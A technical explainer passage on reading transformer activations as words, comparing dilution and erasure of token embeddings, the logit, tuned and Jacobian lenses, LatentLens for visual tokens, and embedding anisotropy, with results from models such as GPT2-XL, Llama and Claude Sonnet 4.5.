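In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, activations get about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, their length grows by a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$. Under the assumption above, a cosine of 0.50 at layer 5 would shrink to about 0.10 at layer 41, even though no layer had removed anything.

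Activations often get longer with depth, but in a few models they get shorter over some layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) found growth in Pythia models, and *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found it in Llama 3.1 8B. It's best to leave the first position in a passage out of any average, because its activation can be far longer than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reaches 310 times the ordinary length at layer 2 (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*).

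A simple way to separate dilution from erasure is to compute the *projection* of the activation on the embedding, $e \cdot h_\ell / \lVert e\rVert$, which is the cosine before dividing by the activation's length. Take an embedding of length 1 and an activation that has grown to length 4.9:

| What the layers have done | Projection | Activation length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
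| Added only perpendicular updates | 1 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Cancelled the embedding | 0 | 4.9 | 0.00 |
| Added the embedding twice more | 3 | 4.9 | 0.61 |

The cosine is lower in the last row than in the first, even though the layers tripled the word's contribution. Real activations also share some directions with all word vectors, so subtracting the average projection on a set of control words makes sense.

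The input word's rank also helps show whether dilution alone explains the fall in its cosine. If the updates are perpendicular to every word's vector, all cosines shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Even if the updates pointed in random directions, the highest cosine among 50,000 unrelated words in GPT2-XL's 1,600 dimensions would typically be only about 0.11, so an input word at 0.20 would still rank first. Since the input words in nostalgebraist's plots fell to ranks in the hundreds or thousands, random dilution can't be the whole explanation. The layers must have cancelled part of the embedding or added vectors that are more similar to other words' embeddings.

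Dilution also affects the model's own computation, because each layer reads a normalized copy of the activation. The embedding therefore reaches layer 41 at about a fifth of the strength it had at layer 5. This may be why activations grow. A layer can't easily cancel old content exactly, because it never receives the activation's true length, but it can outweigh old content by writing new content slightly larger. A later layer with large enough weights could still read the embedding, so dilution doesn't erase it as cancellation would.

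### Evidence that layers erase and rewrite words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether token information is actually erased in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For every layer, they trained linear classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. A classifier trained for its own layer can adjust to activations with larger norms, so dilution alone should reduce its accuracy much less than it reduces cosine similarity.

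On ordinary text, the classifiers gradually got worse from layer to layer at naming the current token and better at naming the next one. But at the last token of a multi-token name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both that token and the preceding one collapsed within the early layers. The same happened at the ends of split words, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 cuts into four pieces. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

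This doesn't prove that the model destroyed the information, because a linear classifier can fail when the information is still there in another form. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of the same names, which suggests that it wasn't caused by the classifiers seeing too few names in training. Erasure is also not very reliable in individual cases. When the researchers used it to pick out split words and names in Wikipedia articles, they found fewer than 2% of those that Llama 2 had processed.

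The evidence for rewriting is better because rewriting makes a similarity rise. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and fed them to models in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", so the models never received the whole word's input embedding. At each layer, they checked whether the activation at the last piece was closer to that embedding than to any other input embedding. In Llama 2 7B, it rarely was in the first few layers. The success rate then rose to over 80% at layer 15 and fell in the later layers. Scoring by cosine instead of dot product gave almost the same curve.

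Dilution can't explain a rise in similarity from zero, so some layers must have added the vector for "cats". Kaplan and colleagues traced such additions to particular MLP updates. They split words with common endings into two parts, such as "eat" and "ing", and removed the MLP updates that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing an equal number of random updates made little difference.

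They then asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in the same way. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% with random updates removed and 41% with the updates that resembled the country's name removed. This shows more than that the word is readable, because removing the updates changed the answers. But they removed whole MLP updates, including any facts about the country that those updates carried, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the part that resembles the word vector.

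For split words, similarity typically rises and then falls across the layers. Misspelled words followed a similar but weaker pattern, with the correct word ranking first about 40% of the time at the peak. For whole words, similarity falls, so averaging whole and split words together could produce a curve that describes neither group.

### How much of the current word remains

An activation can have low similarity to an ordinary word's input embedding and still contain nearly complete information about the word. For example, a nearest-neighbour search in GPT-2 compares the activation at the end of a 128-token passage with 50,257 reference vectors, one for each token, using cosine similarity. When the reference vectors come from activations for each token read by itself, the search finds the current token in 35 to 77% of cases, depending on the layer. When they have been trained to fit activations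 from real text, it finds the token in 98% of cases at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10.

The two sets of references are similar, with a median cosine of 0.91 between matching vectors. Yet the late layers seem to have mostly lost the current word when measured with one set and mostly kept it when measured with the other. A falling curve may therefore reflect a poor reference vector more than a change in what the activation contains. This result is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding because most positions in ordinary text are not the end of a multi-token name.

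The kind of model also matters. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) directly compared activations with input embeddings in BERT, an older Google model that reads a passage in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. Others had fine-tuned the version they used to classify film reviews. At the word "ashamed" in one review, the embedding closest to the activation was that of "ashamed" itself through layer 9 of 12. It came second at layer 10, behind a marker that ends the passage, and was no longer in the top five by layer 11.

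BERT doesn't have to predict the next word at each position, which may be why the original word stayed identifiable through many more layers than in GPT-2. Conti and colleagues caution, based on earlier work on BERT, that an activation can still be traced to its original token after its content has changed. At layer 9, the activation for "ashamed" could also contain a judgement about the film that the nearest word wouldn't reveal.

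### When the predicted word appears

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and found little progress toward the final prediction until about halfway through the layers. They propose that a model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then converts those features into candidate next words, and finally suppresses the wrong candidates. Neurons that raise the probability of particular words become common in the second half of the layers, but near the end, neurons that lower the probability of particular words outnumber them. They stress that the stages overlap and describe averages, so a model may process a particular word differently. The Jacobian lens also divides the layers into bands, but it measures something different.

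In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues argue that early layers do make predictions, but mostly of very common words. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens, which applies a trained map to each layer's activations before the logit lens. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer guessed a word outside the thousand most common, later layers changed it nearly every time.

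On the same models, by contrast, the plain logit lens's early guesses were mostly rarer words. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers, where it returns more or less arbitrary words, which are usually rare because most words in a vocabulary are rare. The average probabilities support this explanation, because the tuned lens gave words probabilities close to the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability.

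However, the common words could come from the tuned lens itself. Its map for each layer includes a constant vector, and if an activation contained nothing useful, the lens could do no better than reproduce general word frequencies. The researchers tested for one such bias by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in early layers. This is evidence against a simple imbalance in training, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses a prediction of "the". It's probably safest to treat such a prediction as a sign that the lens extracted nothing more specific from the activation.

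The later part of the curve depends on what the model has to predict, so a single average for the layer at which the answer appears would hide important differences. With the tuned lens, words such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For three-token answers to factual questions in Pythia, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because the first token of a name makes the rest much easier to predict.

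Gupta and colleagues also checked the timing without a lens. They took activations from prompts that asked whether a text was positive or negative and moved them into multiple-choice prompts with answers A to D. The models still answered with a letter when this was done in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was done after a transition partway through the network. So after that transition, the activation at the last position determined which set of answers the model chose from, which fits the rise of the next-word curve.

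The newest model in these word-level studies is Llama 3 8B, from 2024. The general shape has held from GPT-2 to Llama 3, but the exact layer numbers need to be measured again for newer or much larger models.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between activations at neighbouring layers is often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. It attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of all activations in a model to point in similar directions. Anisotropy probably contributes, but each layer also adds its output to the activation it receives, and this sum is enough to produce high values by itself.

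Suppose a layer adds an update $u$ that is perpendicular to the current activation $h_\ell$. The derivation for dilution applies again, with $h_\ell$ in place of the embedding:

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert u\rVert^2/\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}$$

If a layer's update is 30% as long as the activation it is added to, and makes that activation about 4.5% longer, as in GPT2-XL, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the layer is 0.96. The layer may have added something entirely new, but most of the vector still comes from earlier layers.

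If all updates have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$. This gives 0.71 between layers 1 and 2, 0.95 between 10 and 11, and 0.98 between 30 and 31. Fernando and Guitchounts found such a rise with depth in Llama 3.1 8B and were surprised by how strongly individual entries of the vector correlated from layer to layer. We should expect some continuity of this kind, because each layer adds its update to the sum of the earlier ones.

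Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average activation at each layer before comparing neighbouring layers in Pythia, which removes the most obvious effect of anisotropy. The similarities still increased with model size. But when they broke the activations down into learned features, many features were active at only one layer for a given token, so activations can stay similar between layers even when the active features change considerably.

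Gahtan and colleagues calculated how much similarity across a whole network should result from adding each layer's update to a running sum. Their measure, *effective depth*, equals the number of layers $L$ if all layers are unrelated and 1 if all are the same. If the updates are perpendicular and have equal statistics, effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for a 32-layer model. It stays below 2 for any number of layers, even though every layer contributes something completely new.

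They then measured 16 models, including Qwen3.5, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. Fifteen scored 20 to 44% below this reference value, so their layers are even more alike than the sum alone would make them. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once the researchers scaled all tokens to the same length. The gap remained after they allowed for the real sizes of the updates, but correlations between updates more than accounted for it. Layers apparently tend to write in directions that earlier layers have already used. A low effective depth is therefore poor evidence that a model's later layers are wasted.

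High similarity between neighbouring layers also doesn't mean that distant layers are similar. In the GPT2-XL example, neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.96, but the cosine between layers 5 and 41 is only 0.20 if all updates between them are perpendicular to what came before. A set of word vectors that fits layer 41 may fit layer 5 badly, even though no single layer changed the activations much.

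Given one activation from a GPT-2 model, a linear classifier can identify the layer it came from with up to 92% accuracy. For GPT2-XL, accuracy is about 60%, compared with 2% for guessing. Part of the signal is length, since later activations are longer. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy drops from 83% to 64% when all activations have the same length, but this is still far above the 4% expected from guessing, so the layers also differ in direction. These results don't prove that each layer encodes words in its own way, because the classifier might simply detect differences between the layers' average vectors, which centring would remove.

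We also can't tell from the additive design whether the logit lens works in a middle layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that normalization and the MLPs make it hard to predict how later layers will respond to a change in an early activation, so we need to test the lens in each model.

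## Correcting for the change of coordinates between layers

A low score for "Japan" in a middle layer may mean that the model isn't representing Japan there. It may also mean that the model represents Japan along a direction that the word's fixed vectors don't share, so the comparison misses it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by translating activations into the final layer's coordinates, or by replacing the fixed word vectors with activations from the middle layers. Either correction can also introduce words that the original activation didn't contain.

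### How a concept can change direction

Take an invented model with two dimensions. In layer 10, it stores "Japan" along the first axis, but the output vector for "Japan" is (0, 1), along the second. At some position the activation is (3, 0). Its dot product with the output vector is 0, and so is the cosine, so the logit lens shows no trace of Japan. Now suppose that a later layer reads the first entry and adds the same amount to the second. The final activation is (3, 3), and "Japan" gets a score of 3. The remaining layers amount to a multiplication by a matrix:

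$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who knew $M$ could apply it to the activation before comparing it with the word's vector. They could also map the word's vector back to layer 10, where it becomes $M^\top(0,1) = (1,1)$, and get the same score of 3.

The same numbers could also arise if the second axis represented "yen" and the later layer looked up Japan's currency. In that case, $M$ is a step in the model's reasoning, and applying it makes an activation that contains only Japan look as if it contained yen. The matrix alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and most disagreements about these methods are about how much of the model's reasoning they include in the correction.

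Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, looked for signs of changing coordinates in Pythia 12B by computing a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together across activations. Two entries with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After removing them, they found that the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. In the models they studied, the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for a method that reads every layer as if it were the last. These differences are only indirect evidence of changing coordinates, since covariance would also change if later layers simply contained different information.

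### The tuned lens

By 2023 there were also practical reasons for a correction, because the logit lens did badly on several models newer than GPT-2. In Belrose and colleagues' example from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had tried keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, but this helped only partly. In the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Nostalgebraist had expected the input token to fade gradually like this in GPT-2 but hadn't found it.

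The logit lens also favoured certain words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large sample and compared them with the final layer's averages. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

Their *tuned lens* adds a trained map for each layer:

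$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The constant vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the change of coordinates. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix and vector together have about 17 million trained parameters per layer.

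Training starts from $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, where the tuned lens equals the logit lens. It then adjusts both to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The model itself stays fixed, and nobody has to label anything. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

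The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, and it lost more accuracy when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). This is what we'd expect if the maps were correcting for a change of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that most affected the lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

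The main objection is that the training objective rewards the map for matching the final prediction by any means, including by predicting what later layers will compute. If an early activation contains enough information to make "yen" a likely answer, the map will learn to produce "yen", even if the model hasn't retrieved the currency yet. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes this as the complaint that the objective is correlational and not causal.

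There is good evidence that this happens. In one test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to infer that a prompt was about Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top word from 38% of the way through the network onward, while two other lenses showed "Mars" first and "red" later. "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's list, but ranked below likely outputs. At the end of a line of poetry, where the next token is whitespace, the tuned lens mostly gave whitespace.

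In the early layers of the same model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and the lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant $b_\ell$. When the researchers removed the constant, the two lenses gave almost the same output. So the tuned lens's better early predictions came from a vector that is the same for every input, which strengthens the suspicion that early guesses of frequent words come from the lens and not the model.

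### The Jacobian lens

These tests come from the appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The J-lens also uses one matrix per layer, but the researchers get it by measuring how a tiny change to an activation changes the final activation, not by training on the model's predictions.

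A *Jacobian* is a table of such effects. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final activation per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average of many Jacobians:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;s\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

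Here $p$ is a passage, $t$ is the position of the change and $s$ is any position from $t$ to the end of the passage. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. Computing the average takes one backward pass per entry of the final activation for each passage, though the backward passes can run in batches. After that, each activation needs only one matrix multiplication. In the invented model above, $J_\ell$ would be exactly $M$. If $J_\ell = I$, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

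Averaging over prompts is meant to deal with the currency problem. In the prompt about Tokyo, slightly more "Japan" makes "yen" more likely. In a prompt about flights it might make "Tokyo" more likely, and in one about food, "sushi". These effects differ from prompt to prompt, so each contributes only a little to the average. Ideally, the effect shared by all the prompts is that more "Japan" makes the model more likely to output "Japan" where the word fits.

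The average includes later positions because a model may compute something many words before using it to predict a word. For instance, at the token "Tokyo", "Japan" may be a poor guess for the next token but a good one for a word in the next sentence.

Like the logit lens, the J-lens is a comparison with a list of word vectors, but the list changes from layer to layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score for a word. With $v_w$ for the output embedding after folding in the normalization gain, it is

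$$s_J(w) = \frac{(J_\ell^\top v_w)\cdot h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

The divisor $r$, the root-mean-square size of $J_\ell h_\ell$, is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The reference vector for "Japan" at layer $\ell$ is therefore $J_\ell^\top v_w$, the output vector mapped back to that layer. Gurnee and colleagues define their J-lens vectors without the gain, as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, so cosines with those vectors still depend on how training split the scale between the gain and the output embeddings. Centring also still matters, because adding the same vector $c$ to every output embedding adds $J_\ell^\top c$ to every J-lens vector.

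### Breaking an activation into words

A ranked list of words can be repetitive, with "big" next to "bigger", and it doesn't show how much of the activation the words account for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also approximate each activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights.

The number of vectors must be limited because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Without a limit, many different sums would reproduce the same activation exactly, and none would be more informative than the others. The researchers usually allow up to 25 vectors. To choose this number, they kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a vector from an equally large set of random directions would. The median stopping point was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the network.

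Even there, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. At least nine tenths of the variance is therefore outside what the lens can express in words, so the top 25 words at a position don't describe the whole activation. But the paper's experiments in which researchers swap one J-lens vector for another suggest that the small part the lens does capture matters a lot for some tasks, so its share of the variance shouldn't be read as its share of the information or importance.

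### Where the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands by depth. In about the first 38% of the layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise. From about 38% to 92%, it often returns words for things that are in neither the prompt nor the next token. In the last few layers, it returns the next token.

Several statistics change near these boundaries. In the middle band, for example, the same word stays at the top from one position to the next far more often than expected by chance. But these statistics all come from the lens, so a lens that fails in early layers could produce the same pattern.

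One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", added a country, and replaced its input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then varied the mixture from all one country to all the other. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two. From about 38% depth, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model changes at that depth, independently of the lens. The researchers leave open the possibility that early layers contain concepts in a form that the J-lens can't read.

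Their appendix also compares the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses:

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens | Logit lens | Do their top words agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Almost never |
| 38–58% | Begins to show intermediate concepts | Mostly misses them | Rarely |
| 62–92% | Shows intermediate concepts | Increasingly shows them too | More and more often |
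| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Almost always |

Between 38 and 58% depth, the average cosine between the two lenses' vectors for the same word rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the lenses' top words still rarely match. Two reference vectors can therefore be fairly similar and give quite different results. In the first band, the J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens because they are confined to a small part of the space. The words that rank highest there may reflect the matrix more than the activation.

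The researchers also compared the lenses more systematically, using six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tasks included multi-step facts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens counted as recovering the concept if the word for it appeared among the lens's top $k$ at any layer, and the researchers combined the results over a range of values of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and word associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. Counting a hit at any layer makes lucky hits more likely for every lens, so the order of the lenses is more informative than their absolute scores.

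The order was reversed for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens was best and the J-lens was worst, behind even the plain logit lens through most of the network. This makes sense because $J_\ell h_\ell$ includes the part that responds to small changes in $h_\ell$ and leaves out everything the later layers would add anyway. It isn't an estimate of the final activation, so next-token accuracy is the wrong test of a J-lens.

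A small model can easily give the opposite impression. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. This counts against the J-lens if the target is an intermediate concept, but we should expect it if the target is the next token. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed amount to each word's score, and the post found that these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency. Without them, the target's rank at the first layer fell from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. A random word would have an average rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens's original rank there was due entirely to these fixed amounts.

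*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, gives a more favourable example. It compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is a single prompt with a known answer, but it shows what the correction looks like in a public model.

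### Why a slope differs from a regression

The tuned lens and the J-lens both put a matrix between the activation and the output embeddings, but they give very different results. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request, explains the difference by comparing the J-lens with a regression. If the model currently represents basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain, including everything that usually follows from basketball. The Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to output if it represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Such a small increase doesn't set off the further processing that a large one would, so the result stays closer to what is in the activation now.

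Suppose, for example, that a later layer adds one unit of "eight" if the activation contains more than one unit of "spider", and nothing otherwise. Half of all activations contain 0 units of "spider" and the other half contain 2. A regression line through these cases rises by half a unit of "eight" for each unit of "spider". The Jacobian measures the slope at each point, which is zero at both 0 and 2 because a tiny change there doesn't cross the threshold. The regression would therefore turn "spider" partly into "eight", while the J-lens would not.

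But this protection has limits. If the later layer instead added half a unit of "eight" for every unit of "spider", the slope would also be one half, and "eight" would enter the J-lens unless this happened in only a few contexts. The J-lens could also miss a concept that later layers use. If the model re-encoded "spider" itself with a threshold, for example, the slope would again be zero.

Gurnee and colleagues tried many variants of the J-lens, such as holding attention patterns fixed or using the median instead of the mean, and report fairly consistent results. Averaging over only 10 prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses. But Nanda doesn't think that correcting the coordinates explains all of the J-lens's advantage, because the variants that ignore later positions beat the logit lens only slightly. Much of the measured gain would then come from including words that the model may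 say later. Gurnee and colleagues found that even these variants looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may not capture this because the concepts are often still readable in later layers.

Nanda expects the J-lens to miss concepts and to produce false positives. It has no single vector for "twenty-two" if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and Barez and colleagues note that a tokenizer may also split "photoperiodism" into several pieces. In Claude, the idea of a prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Nanda also expects the vectors to be noisy even for concepts that have their own token, because averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find a direction. He and his students reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, but he considers the method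 more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and would like more data on how often it is wrong.

One matrix per layer may also be too few. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant called the J++-lens, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately in each, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. This allows different translations in different kinds of text, but averaging over fewer contexts may cancel less of what the model does only in those contexts.

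### Comparing activations with other activations

A different solution is to leave the activation alone and find reference vectors that are already in the right coordinates. Krojer and colleagues do this with LatentLens, in three steps:

1. Run a large set of sentences through the model and store the activations at each token, with the sentence as a label.
2. Take the cosine similarity between the activation under study and every stored activation.
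3. Return the closest matches, with their words and sentences.

They used 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with human-written descriptions of small regions. To save space, they stored activations at only eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. Matches can come from any of these layers. For one image patch, the closest match was the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

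The main test of LatentLens, which compares activations with words in whole sentences, used *visual tokens*, the vectors by which image patches enter a language model. LatentLens found a fitting word for 68% of these tokens, compared with 32% for input embeddings and 24% for the logit lens. In the nine models that the researchers trained, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60 and 85% at every layer. The logit lens was below 25% in the lower layers of all nine, but reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the models built on OLMo, where output embeddings are a better fit.

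Because the stored activations come from several layers, the results also show which layer's coordinates fit best. In one OLMo model, visual tokens that had just entered the network were most similar to text activations from layer 8. In one Qwen2 model, the best match always came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was at. Fan and colleagues compared vector lengths and also found that visual tokens resemble text activations from the middle layers more than they resemble input embeddings. So an input embedding can be the wrong reference even for a vector at the input.

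The tuned lens didn't solve this problem. Krojer and colleagues trained it on visual tokens for four of their models. Compared with the logit lens, the share of tokens with a fitting word rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three. In the model where the logit lens had worked best, the share fell from 34% to 25%, while LatentLens reached 72%. Training a map to predict the next token does little to make it preserve a description of the picture.

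### How far to trust the 68%

GPT-5 received the five closest words and the picture with the patch marked, and it counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. The word could name something in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture.

To check these judgments, the researchers rated 1,020 cases themselves, spread over all three methods. They agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. If GPT-5 was wrong in the other 15.6% of cases, equally often for each method, and every error favoured LatentLens over input embeddings, the figure for LatentLens would fall from 68% to about 52% and the figure for input embeddings would rise from 32% to about 48%. Judging errors alone probably don't explain the gap, although the human raters were the developers of LatentLens.

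The captions are a more serious concern because people wrote them to describe pictures, so even a random word from them has a fair chance of fitting a picture. The full vocabulary includes pieces of code, word fragments and words in other languages, which rarely fit one. LatentLens can also use the stored sentence to complete a word, so GPT-5 saw "belfry" where another method might have returned only "elf". Neither advantage has anything to do with the change of coordinates. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may influence the results and may partly explain why nearly half of the matched words are nouns.

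Two of their tests suggest how much the corpus contributes. After only 100 training steps, LatentLens found fitting words for 12% of visual tokens using the same captions, so the captions alone can't produce a share close to 68%. In the other test, they trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The share was about 38%, 34 points lower than in the comparable captioning model, and the words counted as fitting were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may reflect what the model had learned about position, but "background" fits almost any picture. A fairer comparison would restrict all three methods to whole words that occur in the captions.

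The choice of sentences in the corpus can also change which word ranks first. In a small test on 20 visual tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the best-matching captions to increase their similarity to the tokens. In 7 cases, another of the original top five words became the closest match. Since a stored activation contains information about its context as well as its own word, a patch that shows a stone tower could match the activation at "clocks" if the sentence also mentions a tower.

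The method can also return the same few matches for almost every activation. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the share of interpretable tokens in three of the publicly available models they had tested. Rescaling each dimension to a common mean and spread raised that share to roughly 50 to 80% across all layers of these models.

A share below 100% isn't necessarily a failure, because some visual tokens may not represent anything a word could name. Fan and colleagues examined groups of visual tokens with *EmbedLens*, their version of the comparison with input embeddings. About 40% of the tokens had nearly the same vectors whatever the picture showed, and removing them didn't reduce the model's performance. These tokens still had closest words, such as "igh" and "jav", because every vector has a closest input embedding.

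Krojer and colleagues also say they haven't tested whether the model uses the information LatentLens finds. A fitting description is evidence that the information is readable, which is the weakest claim a similarity score might support.

### Choosing a correction

The right choice depends on the question. In the prompt about the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, the tuned lens is the better tool for finding when "yen" becomes predictable, because it is trained to predict the model's output. But "yen" may appear in the lens's predictions before the model has computed it, and in early layers the top word may come from the constant $b_\ell$. Running the lens again without the constant is an easy way to check whether the constant produced the top word.

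The J-lens is the better choice for finding "Japan", starting about a third of the way through the network. The logit lens is a good second check in later layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that it recovers much of the same content without any fitting. If the J-lens shows both "Japan" and "yen" at the same layer, we can't tell from this result whether the model has already looked up the currency or $J_\ell$ added "yen" because the two words are associated in many contexts.

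Contextual reference vectors make sense when the concept has no token of its own, as with "Burkina Faso", or when the activation comes from something other than text. They also separate what a vector contains from what the model might output next. For an image of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned continuations such as "potato". The corpus that supplies the reference vectors should resemble the material under study. If it consists only of sentences about the expected answer, the closest match will be about that answer whatever the activation contains.

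When a researcher compares an activation at an ordinary word with contextual references, the closest stored activation will often come from the same word in a similar sentence. At the final "the" of the Tokyo prompt, for example, the label may just be "the". Any sign of Japan would then have to come from the sentences around the matches, and the researcher would need to compare those sentences with the ones returned for similar prompts about other countries.

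## High similarity caused by the shape of the vector space

None of these corrections shows how high a score two unrelated vectors would get. In GPT-Neo 125M, the input embeddings of two random tokens have an average cosine of more than 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in GPT-2 small, a model of about the same size. A cosine of 0.9 between two words would therefore be far above average in GPT-2 small but ordinary in GPT-Neo.

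These high similarity scores come from the shape of the whole set of vectors, regardless of what the words mean. The usual remedy is to subtract an average, which works well in simple cases but can also remove the signal a researcher is looking for.

### A large shared mean

The average of all GPT-Neo's embeddings is a long vector, and a typical embedding has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. This alone explains the high scores. Scale every embedding to length one and write $m$ for the direction of the average. Then

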